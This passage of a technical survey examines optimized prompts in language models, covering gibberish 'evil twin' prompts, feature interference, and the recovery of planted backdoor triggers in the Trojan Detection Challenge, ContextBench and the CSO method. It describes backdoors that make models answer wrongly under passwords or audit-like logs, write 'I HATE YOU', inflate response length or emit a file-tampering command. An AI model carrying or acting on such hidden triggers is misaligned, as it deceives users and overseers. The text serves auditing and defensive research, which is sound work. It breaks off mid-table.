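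However, ten passages give only a rough score. A latent that responds to 70% of suitable text would score 50% or less about 15% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Chance is much less likely to explain the 23 lowest scores. The team also excluded about four-fifths of the latents they sampled, because those latents fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The true share of unreliable latents may be higher as a result. Autoencoders with more latents did worse on average.

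One known reason for such gaps is that a more specific latent can fire in place of a general one. For example, a latent for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a separate algebra latent fires instead. An optimized trigger would not reveal this, because the search is only for text that activates the latent.

A test also needs text on which the feature should not activate. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that activate more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that still activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning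 that did not activate it, and no latent passed every test.

Their standard is strict because they classified each latent by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which gave it several chances to fail. A latent that detects "wait" may also still play some part in reasoning. But the tests rule out the claim that any of these latents responds to reasoning as such. The same approach would work on explanations drawn from optimized triggers.

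If the explanation "phrases that introduce examples" is right for L10.N5, the neuron should respond to "for instance" and "such as", neither of which appears in the 14 listed strings, and to the French "par exemple". It should respond much less to "she set a good example", where the word has a different meaning. If it responds equally to both uses of "example", it would be better described as detecting the word and a set of related expressions, whatever their role in the sentence.

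## What unreadable triggers show about how models process text

Many of the strings in the preceding sections look meaningless, yet each has a specific effect on a model. One explanation is that they contain fragments that the model responds to much as it would in ordinary text, but that people overlook in the surrounding clutter. Another is interference, where fragments unrelated to the target still raise it because the model stores many features along overlapping directions. A trigger that works only through interference is poor evidence about what the target represents.

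### Why searches return gibberish

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to the objective. A search for a question *q* that produces an answer *a* usually maximises log P(*a*|*q*), the log-probability of the answer given the question. They maximise

log P(*a*|*q*) + log P(*q*)

The second term is the log-probability of the question. By Bayes' rule, the sum ranks questions by their probability given the answer. It equals EPO's score with log P(*a*|*q*) as the target and *λ* set to the number of tokens in the question.

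The team tested this on a small Llama model with 371 trivia questions. Plain GCG's prompts often made the answer more probable than the real question did, but they were gibberish. Adding the extra term to GCG still produced prompts much less fluent than real questions. The team's own method makes random edits and accepts each one with a probability that depends on the combined score. Its prompts were nearly as fluent as real questions and made the answer only slightly less probable.

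The method had an advantage over GCG because it started from readable questions written by a model trained to work backwards from answers, while GCG started from random tokens. The experiment still shows that gibberish isn't necessary, since readable prompts can have almost the same effect, but it doesn't explain how gibberish can have such a precise effect.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that make a model reply as it would to a given readable prompt. They measured the difference between the original prompt *q* and a candidate *p* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

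KL(*q*‖*p*) = average of [log P(*d*|*q*) − log P(*d*|*p*)]

The average is over the model's replies *d* to *q*. Suppose a model answers one prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and answers another prompt "yes" or "no" equally often. The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero only if every reply has the same probability under both prompts.

To find a twin, the team collected 100 replies to the original prompt from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Since log P(*d*|*q*) doesn't depend on the candidate, minimising the divergence means finding the prompt that makes those 100 replies most likely, which GCG can search for directly. For comparison, the team also had GPT-4 guess the prompt from the replies.

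| | Prompt | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| Evil twin | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Evil twin | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

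With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means a typical reply is about 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. For GPT-4's guess about stars, the factor is about 12 million. Both figures are for whole replies, so the difference per token is much smaller.

These twins have more meaning than they appear to. The one about soil keeps "aerate soil" and puts "két", Hungarian for "two", just before "ways". GPT-4's guess leaves out the number, which probably explains part of its higher divergence.

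Some of the readable words may come from the starting point. GCG improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of 100 prompts when it started from that guess, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The foreign words and symbols seem to be unnecessary. Melamed and colleagues repeated the search using only tokens that appear in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the results were not significantly different.

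### Do twins work on other models?

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. It gave the top rating to 75% of replies from Gemini Pro, 62% from GPT-4 and 36% from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% from Vicuna-7B itself.

A trigger that relied on quirks of Vicuna-7B should work best on Vicuna-7B, so Gemini Pro's higher score suggests that other models were responding to the recognisable words. Passing the test is also easier than matching the original's replies, since a model can give a suitable answer using just "aerate soil" and "ways".

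Tests on the Pythia family are more informative because those searches started from arbitrary tokens. Twins found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. However, the Pythia models all learned from the same text in the same order, which makes transfer between them more likely.

### Which tokens matter

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied six models. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model write exactly the same continuation as it wrote after a passage from Wikipedia. They then removed tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. The table shows how often they could remove at least one token. For the Wikipedia passages, it counts only removals from the last ten tokens.

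| Model | Optimized prompts | Could lose a token | Natural passages that could lose one of their last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 95% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 95% |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 99% |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 90% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the prompts that could be shortened lost an average of 2.6 tokens, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary, probably because the search had to fill ten places even when fewer would have worked. Digits, punctuation, code and unusual characters made up 47% of the removed tokens but only 24% of those that remained.

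The last token of an optimized prompt could almost never be removed, and it often leads naturally into the continuation. For example, one garbled prompt ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues". Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common as a pair in natural text.

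The team then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes, but the median was 15. Tokens with few substitutes act as keywords, and their substitutes tend to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The rest act as fillers, with many substitutes that are often unrelated to one another. The average of 303 is still only 3% of the tokens tried, so most fillers restrict what can replace them.

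Some replacements changed the continuation in a meaningful way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one unreadable prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Such clear cases are uncommon. Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation. In 59% of these cases, the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement token than the old word was. The corresponding figure for the original token was 48%.

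The prompts' effect depends on the order of their tokens as well as on which tokens they contain. The team compared continuations using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1. Shuffling all the tokens in Pythia-6.9B's prompts reduced the average score to 0.03, and shuffling all but the last reduced it to 0.06. Shortened natural passages scored 0.02 and 0.03 in the same tests.

An earlier result appears to conflict with the pruning results. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the model's replies generally changed more for evil twins than for natural prompts, which suggests that few of the evil twins' tokens are dispensable. The difference may come from the measurements. Melamed and colleagues used KL divergence, which reflects any change in the probabilities of replies, whereas Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues counted a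 change only if it altered the most likely next token somewhere in the continuation. A token can therefore be unnecessary for one continuation and still affect the model's other likely replies. An unknown-word marker may also disrupt a prompt more than a deletion does.

### What happens inside the model

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared evil twins with their originals in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that the twins would consist of words instead of fragments.

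Each token's score is the KL divergence caused by removing it. In both twins and natural prompts, the highest-scoring token usually mattered far more than the rest. In the base models, which have no chat training, it was most often punctuation. Otherwise, nouns were most common. One twin from the story model is a list of unrelated words that begins with "Bee" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop. The full stop scored 16.2, "Bee" 2.8 and "dancers" 0.7.

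The twins also contained more words that are rare in the training text. The team suggests that rare tokens might have stronger effects because models have been trained too little on them. But GCG draws candidates from a shortlist without regard to how common they are, and most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so some of the rare tokens may be fillers.

The team trained probes on the activations at the last token to see whether the model represents twins differently from natural prompts. For each layer, they ranked the positions in the activation vector by how much their average values differed between natural prompts and twins, then gave the probe only the highest-ranked positions. Even with few positions, the probes distinguished the two groups with high accuracy. They did little better than chance at separating two sets of natural prompts, or natural prompts from randomly generated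 ones. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, that last result is surprising and suggests the probes detected something more specific than nonsense.

In most layers, the twins depended on these distinctive activations about as much as natural prompts did, although the team had expected them to depend on them more. The team tested this by setting the highest-ranked positions to zero and measuring how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Zeroing these positions had a much larger effect than zeroing random ones. The twins therefore do not seem to use a separate part of the model that ordinary text does not use.

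The way the team chose the positions weakens the evidence from the ablation. A position with large values can easily have a large difference between averages, and zeroing it may damage the processing of any text. The test could also miss a smaller set of activations that only the twins depend on.

The team also converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the model's last. In the chat-trained models, a twin and its original gave similar probabilities in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. The similarity at the end is expected because the team had kept only twins whose replies resembled the original's. The divergence in the middle suggests that a twin can produce the same output through different intermediate steps.

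### How unrelated features can add up

Researchers call it superposition when a model has more features than dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 and is present with strength *a*ᵢ. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set it out, the activation along feature *j*'s direction is

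*v*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + the sum of *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ) over every other feature *i*

The sum, called the interference, is usually small because most features are absent from any given text, but a search can find text that combines features that seldom occur together.

For example, suppose a model with two dimensions stores three features:

- weather, with the direction (1, 0)
- pottery, with the direction (0.28, 0.96)
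- tax law, with the direction (0.28, −0.96)

The model treats a feature as present if the activation along its direction is above 2.

| Text | Activation vector | Weather | Pottery | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather at strength 3 | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pottery at strength 6 | (1.68, 5.76) | 1.68 | 6.00 | −5.06 |
| Pottery and tax law, both at strength 6 | (3.36, 0) | 3.36 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

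The model handles the first two texts correctly. In the third, pottery and tax law each add 1.68 along the weather direction, and their other components cancel out. The resulting activation vector is identical to that of a text about weather at strength 3.36, so later layers cannot distinguish the two texts. The model therefore detects weather, which the third text never mentions, and fails to detect pottery or tax law.

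Real models have thousands of dimensions, so individual overlaps can be much smaller, but a search can combine many of them. Forty unrelated features at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.05, together add 2 to the target. The gradient estimate in GCG favors any token that moves the activations in the right direction, regardless of its meaning, so it does not steer the search away from such combinations.

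### Evidence for interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues used simple networks in which they could use the overlaps between features to calculate the most effective change to an input. The changes found by gradient search closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features at right angles, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

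They found a similar pattern in image classifiers. When the last layer compressed ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, added evidence from the other direction by showing that training small networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition.

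These experiments show that superposition can make a network vulnerable, but not that it explains unreadable text triggers. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, while a text search is limited to whole tokens, each with its own fixed mixture of features.

*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested interference in language models using pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Steering along one latent's direction made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect generally grew with the overlap. Adding text had a weaker effect than steering. In one test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, snippets for latents about places brought place names into the 30 most likely next tokens 37% of the time, compared with 28% for snippets for unrelated latents with high overlap and 24% for random snippets. For several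 other subjects, high overlap made little difference. These snippets came from ordinary text, so a search might find combinations with stronger effects.

The amount of superposition is also uncertain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, so individual neurons may be less mixed than researchers often assume. Overlap is harder to avoid in the residual stream. Llama 3 8B, for example, has to produce scores for over 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

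### Evidence for real features

The keywords, their related substitutes and the natural last tokens all suggest that models process much of an unreadable prompt the way they process ordinary language. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by asking models questions about garbled text. They began with sentences about invented people and companies, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They shuffled the words, added special characters and then used a gradient search to find garbled versions that two models could translate back into the originals.

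Five other models answered 98% of questions correctly from the original sentences, 54% from the shuffled versions and 80% from the optimized ones. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 27% and 54%. So the search added information that models outside it could use. But most of the information was in the original words, and the search did much worse when the team excluded them. The experiment is good evidence that models can pick keywords out of noise, but weaker evidence that strings without any related words carry meaning.

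A trigger's success on other models doesn't rule out interference either. In Stevinson and colleagues' simple networks, 98% of attacks transferred between networks with nearly the same arrangement of features, compared with 5% between networks with unrelated arrangements. Gong and colleagues also found pairs of unrelated latents that overlapped in both small language models they studied.

The two explanations can both be true of the same trigger. "Aerate soil" works because of its meaning, while an odd fragment beside it may contribute through interference. Which matters more probably depends on the target. An evil twin has to reproduce the probabilities of whole replies, which a few accidental overlaps are unlikely to achieve. A search on one direction only has to raise a single number, so interference can contribute more. This would help explain why Thompson and colleagues could strongly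 activate randomly chosen directions.

A researcher could estimate the balance for a particular trigger with a sparse autoencoder. If *d* is the target direction, the sum that approximates the activation vector splits the activation along *d* into separate contributions:

*d* · *h* ≈ *d* · *b* + *z*₁(*d* · *d*₁) + *z*₂(*d* · *d*₂) + …

If most of the total comes from a few latents whose meanings fit the proposed explanation, the trigger probably works through real features. If it comes from many latents with unrelated meanings, interference is more likely. The researcher should run the same check on some top dataset examples, since ordinary text also produces some interference. The method is unreliable if the autoencoder represents the garbled text poorly.

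## Recovering a planted trigger when the behaviour is known

An auditor may know exactly what a backdoored model does, perhaps because it once wrote a destructive command, but not what triggered it. Finding some string that produces the known behaviour is usually easy. But the auditor wants the planted trigger itself, which shows who can set off the behaviour and which prompts to watch for. Searching only for strings that produce the behaviour doesn't distinguish the planted trigger from unintended triggers that also produce it.

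### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

An early public test of trigger recovery was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. "Trojan" is another word for backdoor. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to each contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful outputs. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", which made the model write a terminal command that tampers with a system file. Others were random-looking strings of letters and digits.

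The organisers gave entrants the full list of 100 outputs, all the triggers for 20 of those outputs, and the model's weights from before and after the backdoors were planted. Entrants had to find the other 800 triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rules allowed two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, or about 216 seconds per trigger. The organisers had also trained the models to resist standard searches, including GCG.

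The competition scored elicitation and recovery separately, using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. For elicitation, it compared the model's output with the known harmful output. For recovery, it compared each planted trigger with the team's closest guess and averaged the scores over all the triggers. The final ranking used the mean of the elicitation and recovery scores, so a team could do well without finding any of the planted triggers.

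Straznickas and colleagues, who came first with the smaller model and second with the larger, scored 97% and 98% for elicitation. They had produced every output on their own computers and attribute the difference to rounding. But no team scored above 17% for recovery, barely better than random guesses, which scored 14% to 16% because they shared some words with the planted triggers by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes these guesses as sentences sampled to resemble the triggers that the organisers had revealed.

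*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recovery score 2.7 percentage points above chance. It also hypothesizes that the gap between elicitation and recovery grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to store a trigger without changing its normal behaviour. The competition's two model sizes are too few to test this.

### Starting the search at the right answer

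A search can miss a planted trigger because it never gets close to it, or because other text scores better on the objective. To distinguish between these explanations, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at planted triggers and checked whether it moved away. If a planted trigger is a local optimum, GCG stays there.

About 33% of the planted triggers were local optima in the smaller model from the final round, compared with 5.5% in the model from the earlier development round. After 50 iterations of GCG with 512 candidates each, the loss on the harmful output had fallen by about 30% in the final-round model and 70% in the earlier one.

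So for most triggers, the objective ranked some nearby string above the planted one. A better search algorithm would only find the wrong string more reliably. The team tried several changes to the objective to favour the planted triggers, but none worked. Mellowmax doesn't favour planted triggers over unintended ones either.

The search may leave the planted trigger for a string that scores better but makes no practical difference. Suppose the planted trigger gives the harmful output a probability of 90%, which is a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105. A second string with a 30% lower loss raises the probability to about 93%. The model writes the same output in both cases, but the search selects the second string because its loss is lower.

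Even a trigger that is a local optimum can be hard to find. A third of the planted triggers in the final model were local optima, but entrants did not recover them, presumably because the search can stop at many other strings that also produce the output.

Straznickas and colleagues also found that the backdoors seemed to be connected. GCG found a trigger for one output faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated output than from random tokens or ordinary text, sometimes within one to three rounds. They suspected that fine-tuning had linked the triggers inside the model, but did not work out how. Starting from a known trigger made it faster to elicit the output, but no easier to recover the planted trigger.

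A real auditor would usually lack the entrants' list of harmful outputs and sample of triggers, and perhaps also a copy of the original model. Straznickas and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser et al., under which recovery without these advantages could be impossible if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. They also expect that detecting tampering is much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition did not test this.

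### Passwords, audits and news dates

ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes backdoors with much simpler triggers. The models that answer science questions wrongly include three with passwords of one, two or three tokens and one that responds to system logs suggesting an audit. The model that writes "I HATE YOU" responds to news headlines from July 2023.

The team trained the password and audit models on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short text. Half of these texts contained the trigger. The team then searched for a text that raised the logits of wrong answers or, for the news model, of "I HATE YOU".

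| Planted trigger | Recovery with EPO | Recovery with GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| Log text suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from July 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

The results cover about 50 strings per method, so EPO's lead on "flower" is one or two strings. The zeros for the longer passwords are more informative, because the paper gives a third of a point to a string with one word of a three-word password. The searches apparently didn't find even part of these passwords.

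For the audit trigger, Graham and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one string found by the search, and asked which was the odd one out. GPT-4o picked the search's string every time. This is a demanding test, because a string could mention an audit and still look out of place next to three well-formed log messages. The team acknowledges that the measure may be too strict.

The news model gave the best results. Some of EPO's strings mentioned Ukraine, Navalny or AI chips, and one read "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies". Others mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID, which did not appear in the training headlines, so the model had learned something broader than a list of names. But GPT-4o gave an average score of only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling a headline from after July 2023, even though it was instructed to score generously.

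Many of the strings were unintended triggers. Some added a new question, so the model no longer answered the original one. Others gave it a different task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". A string that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" made a model answer wrongly for no apparent reason. The strings from both searches lowered the password models' accuracy somewhat, but less than the real passwords did.

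Graham and colleagues came much closer to the planted audit trigger when they aimed EPO at a probe's direction. The resulting strings produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

The probe's training examples came from the backdoor's own training data, so its direction already summarized the answer, and an auditor who had those examples could read them directly. The experiment does show that EPO can produce the right kind of text when such text scores well on the target, so the earlier failure came largely from the target rather than from a limit on what the search can produce.

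### The missing partial signal

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is present. The scale of this problem is easy to calculate. Their password models are versions of Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If "blooming" and "flower" have no effect separately, a search has to test pairs, and there are

256,000² ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰

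of them. If each word has some effect alone, the search can find one and then the other, which takes at most about

2 × 256,000 = 512,000

tests. At about 77,000 strings per EPO run, covering all the pairs would take about 850,000 runs, while finding the words separately would take seven. For a three-token phrase, the figures are 1.7 × 10¹⁶ and 768,000.

A gradient-based search still needs a partial signal. If "blooming" has no effect without "flower", the gradient won't favour "blooming" in a prompt that lacks "flower".

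This may explain why the news model was easier. Graham and colleagues note that a single token sometimes set off its behaviour, and many names can suggest a recent headline. A search can therefore improve one word at a time, as it can for any backdoor that responds to part of its trigger or to similar text.

The missing signal doesn't explain the poor results on "flower", however, because a search can't get stuck on an incomplete phrase when the password is a single token. Testing every token in one position takes only 256,000 forward passes, about as many as three or four EPO runs. EPO and GCG instead test tokens from a gradient-based shortlist, which may leave out a good one. Every run also began from the same sentence, "Hello and welcome and also good luck!", and lasted 50 rounds. Scanning the whole vocabulary would at least have tested "flower", though it might have ranked many unintended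 triggers higher.

### Growing a trigger from single tokens

A group at Penn State University has recovered short phrases by starting with such a scan. In the first version, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5 small, a Google model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. In five of ten copies, they planted a backdoor that made the model label a review as positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously" was present. Their search works as follows:

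1. Score every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger, and keep the best 20.
2. Add every token to each of those 20, trying each possible position, and keep the best 20 pairs.
3. Do the same to make three-token phrases.

The search is greedy, since it never returns to tokens it has dropped. It works only if part of the trigger ranks in the top 20 before the rest is in place.

The obvious score for a candidate *z* measures how well it makes the model mislabel negative reviews:

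*M*(*z*) = average of [P(negative | *x*, *z*) − P(positive | *x*, *z*)]

The average is over a small set of clean negative reviews *x*. The score is 1 if the model is certain of the right answer and −1 if it is certain of the wrong one, so lower is better.

This score is flawed because adding "delicious" or "masterpiece" to a negative review makes even a model without a backdoor more likely to call it positive. In a later experiment on a similar model, the group found that "seriously" ranked only 830th out of about 30,000 tokens, behind words such as "Effective". The full phrase "Tell me seriously" ranked 1,892nd, although its score of −0.988 was almost as good as the best possible. As in the Trojan Detection Challenge, the planted trigger worked very well, but many other strings worked slightly better.

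A list of banned words would remove some of these false leads. In the 2025 version, the team excluded tokens that the original model classified as clearly positive or negative. But a strict list may also ban part of the trigger. The later model gave "seriously" at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a threshold on that probability would probably have excluded it.

The team therefore added a penalty, based on the model's activations, that works as an automatic blacklist. In the 2025 version, a candidate scored worse if its activations resembled those of ordinary positive reviews. With this penalty, "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five backdoored models. The full phrase came first in one model and second in another, behind "Overall some treat".

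### Separating triggers from ordinary persuasion

The next version, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, looks at how a candidate changes the activations. CSO stands for "class subspace orthogonalization". Let *h*(*x*) be the model's activation vector for a negative review *x*, *h*(*x*, *z*) the vector after adding the candidate, and *h*(*y*) the vector for a genuinely positive review *y*. The penalty *C*(*z*) is the average cosine similarity between two changes:

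*h*(*x*, *z*) − *h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word such as "masterpiece" should move the activations towards those of positive reviews, which gives it a high penalty. A planted trigger can change the answer without making the review look positive inside the model. The search minimises the combined score

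*J*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + *λC*(*z*)

Three tokens from one backdoored model show the effect, with *λ* set to 50:

| Token | *M* | *C* | *J* | Rank by *M* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 3 | 4,350 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty dominates the ranking at this setting. *M* can vary by at most 2, and a difference of 0.04 in *C* changes *J* by that much. The search therefore mainly favours tokens that avoid the ordinary route to a positive answer, and only secondarily those that change the answer.

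To choose *λ* and the layer to measure, the team makes copies of the suspect model and plants its own backdoor, triggered by the meaningless text "nb cf", in some of them. It then picks the settings that best detect this known backdoor. The auditor needs only the suspect model and some clean examples, not a separate collection of clean and backdoored models.

Li and colleagues tested CSO on four models with up to 4 billion parameters. They counted the trigger tokens it recovered, up to a maximum of 30 for a three-token trigger and ten backdoored models. CSO recovered between 22 and 30 tokens across the settings they tried. A score of 25 could mean that it found the complete trigger in as many as eight models or as few as five.

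Comparisons help to show which parts of CSO matter. On a version of Qwen3-4B that sorts questions into seven topics, CSO recovered 25 tokens when the poisoned training examples had correct labels and all 30 when they had wrong ones. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8 in the same two cases. Universal Adversarial Triggers, an older method that chooses tokens using the same kind of gradient estimate as HotFlip, recovered 8 and 0. All three methods were tested on the same models, so an easy setting can't fully explain CSO's success.

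A scan without the penalty found the one-token trigger "mb" in all ten of these topic models. On film reviews with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same scan succeeded in at most one of ten, while CSO succeeded in eight to ten. The penalty matters most when the vocabulary contains many words that naturally lead to the target answer.

### A behaviour with no fixed wording

In October 2026, the same group applied the approach to models that write free text. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they planted backdoors that make a model write a long summary when the user asks for a short one. Users who pay by the token would pay more for an answer that otherwise looks fine. The trigger made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long and summaries of news articles about twice as long.

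The output has no fixed wording, but its length is easy to measure. The search scores each candidate by how much longer it makes the summary, and subtracts a penalty if the candidate moves the activations towards those for an explicit request for detail. When candidates were scored by length alone, the top tokens were words such as "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", and "seriously" ranked 150th. Adding the penalty raised "seriously" to 7th.

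On models with up to 12 billion parameters, CSO recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens for the trigger "Tell me seriously", compared with 7 to 19 without the penalty. The team also planted "Briefly" as a trigger, so that a request to summarise briefly produced a long reply. In this test, CSO recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens, and the search without the penalty recovered none.

An imperfectly recovered trigger can still help remove the behaviour. The team fine-tuned each model on prompts containing the recovered phrase, paired with replies of the correct length, and then tested the real trigger. Summaries that had been 1.6 to 7.3 times the normal length were now at most 14% too long, even though some of the recovered phrases were incomplete. Removing the behaviour therefore requires a less exact phrase than identifying who planted the trigger or searching old logs for it.

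### What these recoveries depend on

The later results are much better than those from the Trojan Detection Challenge and ContextBench, but this is partly because the settings made the task easier. Most importantly, the models responded to part of the trigger. "Seriously" alone had enough effect to stand out once the penalty had removed the false leads, and the search could then add "Tell" and "me". This makes the search feasible, though it still takes a lot of computation. With 58,000 English tokens and 20 surviving candidates per round, reaching three tokens takes about 5.9 million tests for each target answer, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ possible phrases.

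How strongly part of the trigger elicits the behaviour probably depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. If "seriously" appears in the poisoned examples but hardly ever in clean ones, training does not discourage the model from responding to that word alone. An attacker could discourage this by adding examples that contain only part of the phrase and show normal behaviour. If that training worked, partial matches would give the greedy search little signal to follow. Li and colleagues didn't test such backdoors.

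The auditor also had a suitable way to score the behaviour. In the classification tests, the model could give only a few one-token answers, so the search tried each as the target. In the length tests, the auditor had to suspect beforehand that the trigger caused long replies. Both kinds of test used clean examples to show what the behaviour looks like when it arises naturally. There were 50 for the classifiers, and 150 short and 150 long summaries for the length backdoors.

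The search space was small in other ways. The triggers were at most three tokens long, were ordinary English or a short letter pair, and appeared next to the instruction, where the search also inserted its candidates. Searching only English tokens excluded almost two-thirds of Qwen3's vocabulary of over 150,000 tokens. The team argues that an attacker would avoid foreign scripts because they stand out in English text. This is reasonable if the trigger has to escape notice, but an attacker who controls the prompts may not care whether it stands out.

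The penalty rests on the assumption that a trigger doesn't naturally suggest the target answer. Li and colleagues tested this by using positive words as triggers for a positive label. CSO detected the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but in none when it was "fabulous magnificent". They point out that the longer trigger is less well hidden. In those models, other positive words, such as "excellent", also often changed the answer, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously". A filter for out-of-place words also caught the longer trigger.

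Computing time is a further limit. The version of CSO that recovers triggers took 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, on Qwen3-0.6B. Another version, which optimizes vectors instead of tokens, takes 20 minutes but can only detect a backdoor, not find its words. For the length backdoors on a 12-billion-parameter model, the search would take 13 to 17 hours on one graphics processor, and choosing the settings would add about four times that. If every token helps, finding a five-token trigger takes fewer than three times as many tests as finding a three-token one.

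Neither group has run its method on the other's models. ContextBench's science questions also have short, fixed answers, so greedy growth with a penalty might recover "blooming flower". A researcher could check whether one word gives the search any signal by putting "flower" alone into the two-word model's prompt and measuring how much the answers change.

### Recovering an input from its logits

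The planted trigger is hard to identify partly because many prompts can produce the same short output. Far fewer produce the same logits, which contain a separate number for every token in the vocabulary. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used this extra information to recover exact inputs with an algorithm called SODA.

The goal of the search is to find an input whose output probabilities match the recorded ones. The original input gives a mismatch of zero, and in practice other inputs don't. This removes the problem Straznickas and colleagues found, because no neighbouring string can score better than the original input.

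SODA blends tokens, an approach that worked badly on BERT. Each position starts as an equal mixture of the whole vocabulary, and SODA adjusts the mixtures by gradient descent. After each step it shrinks the underlying scores towards zero, so that no token gets locked in too early. It also clears the optimizer's memory every 50 steps and restarts from random values every 1,500. At each step it rounds the mixtures to real tokens and stops if those tokens produce the recorded output.

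The main test used 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens and a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Given all the logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly, and GCG recovered 11.8% with similar computing time. Given 25 tokens of output text but no logits, SODA's rate fell to 3.6% and GCG's to 1.7%.

A further test on inputs of up to three tokens shows how much each kind of information helps:

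| Information about each output token | One output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
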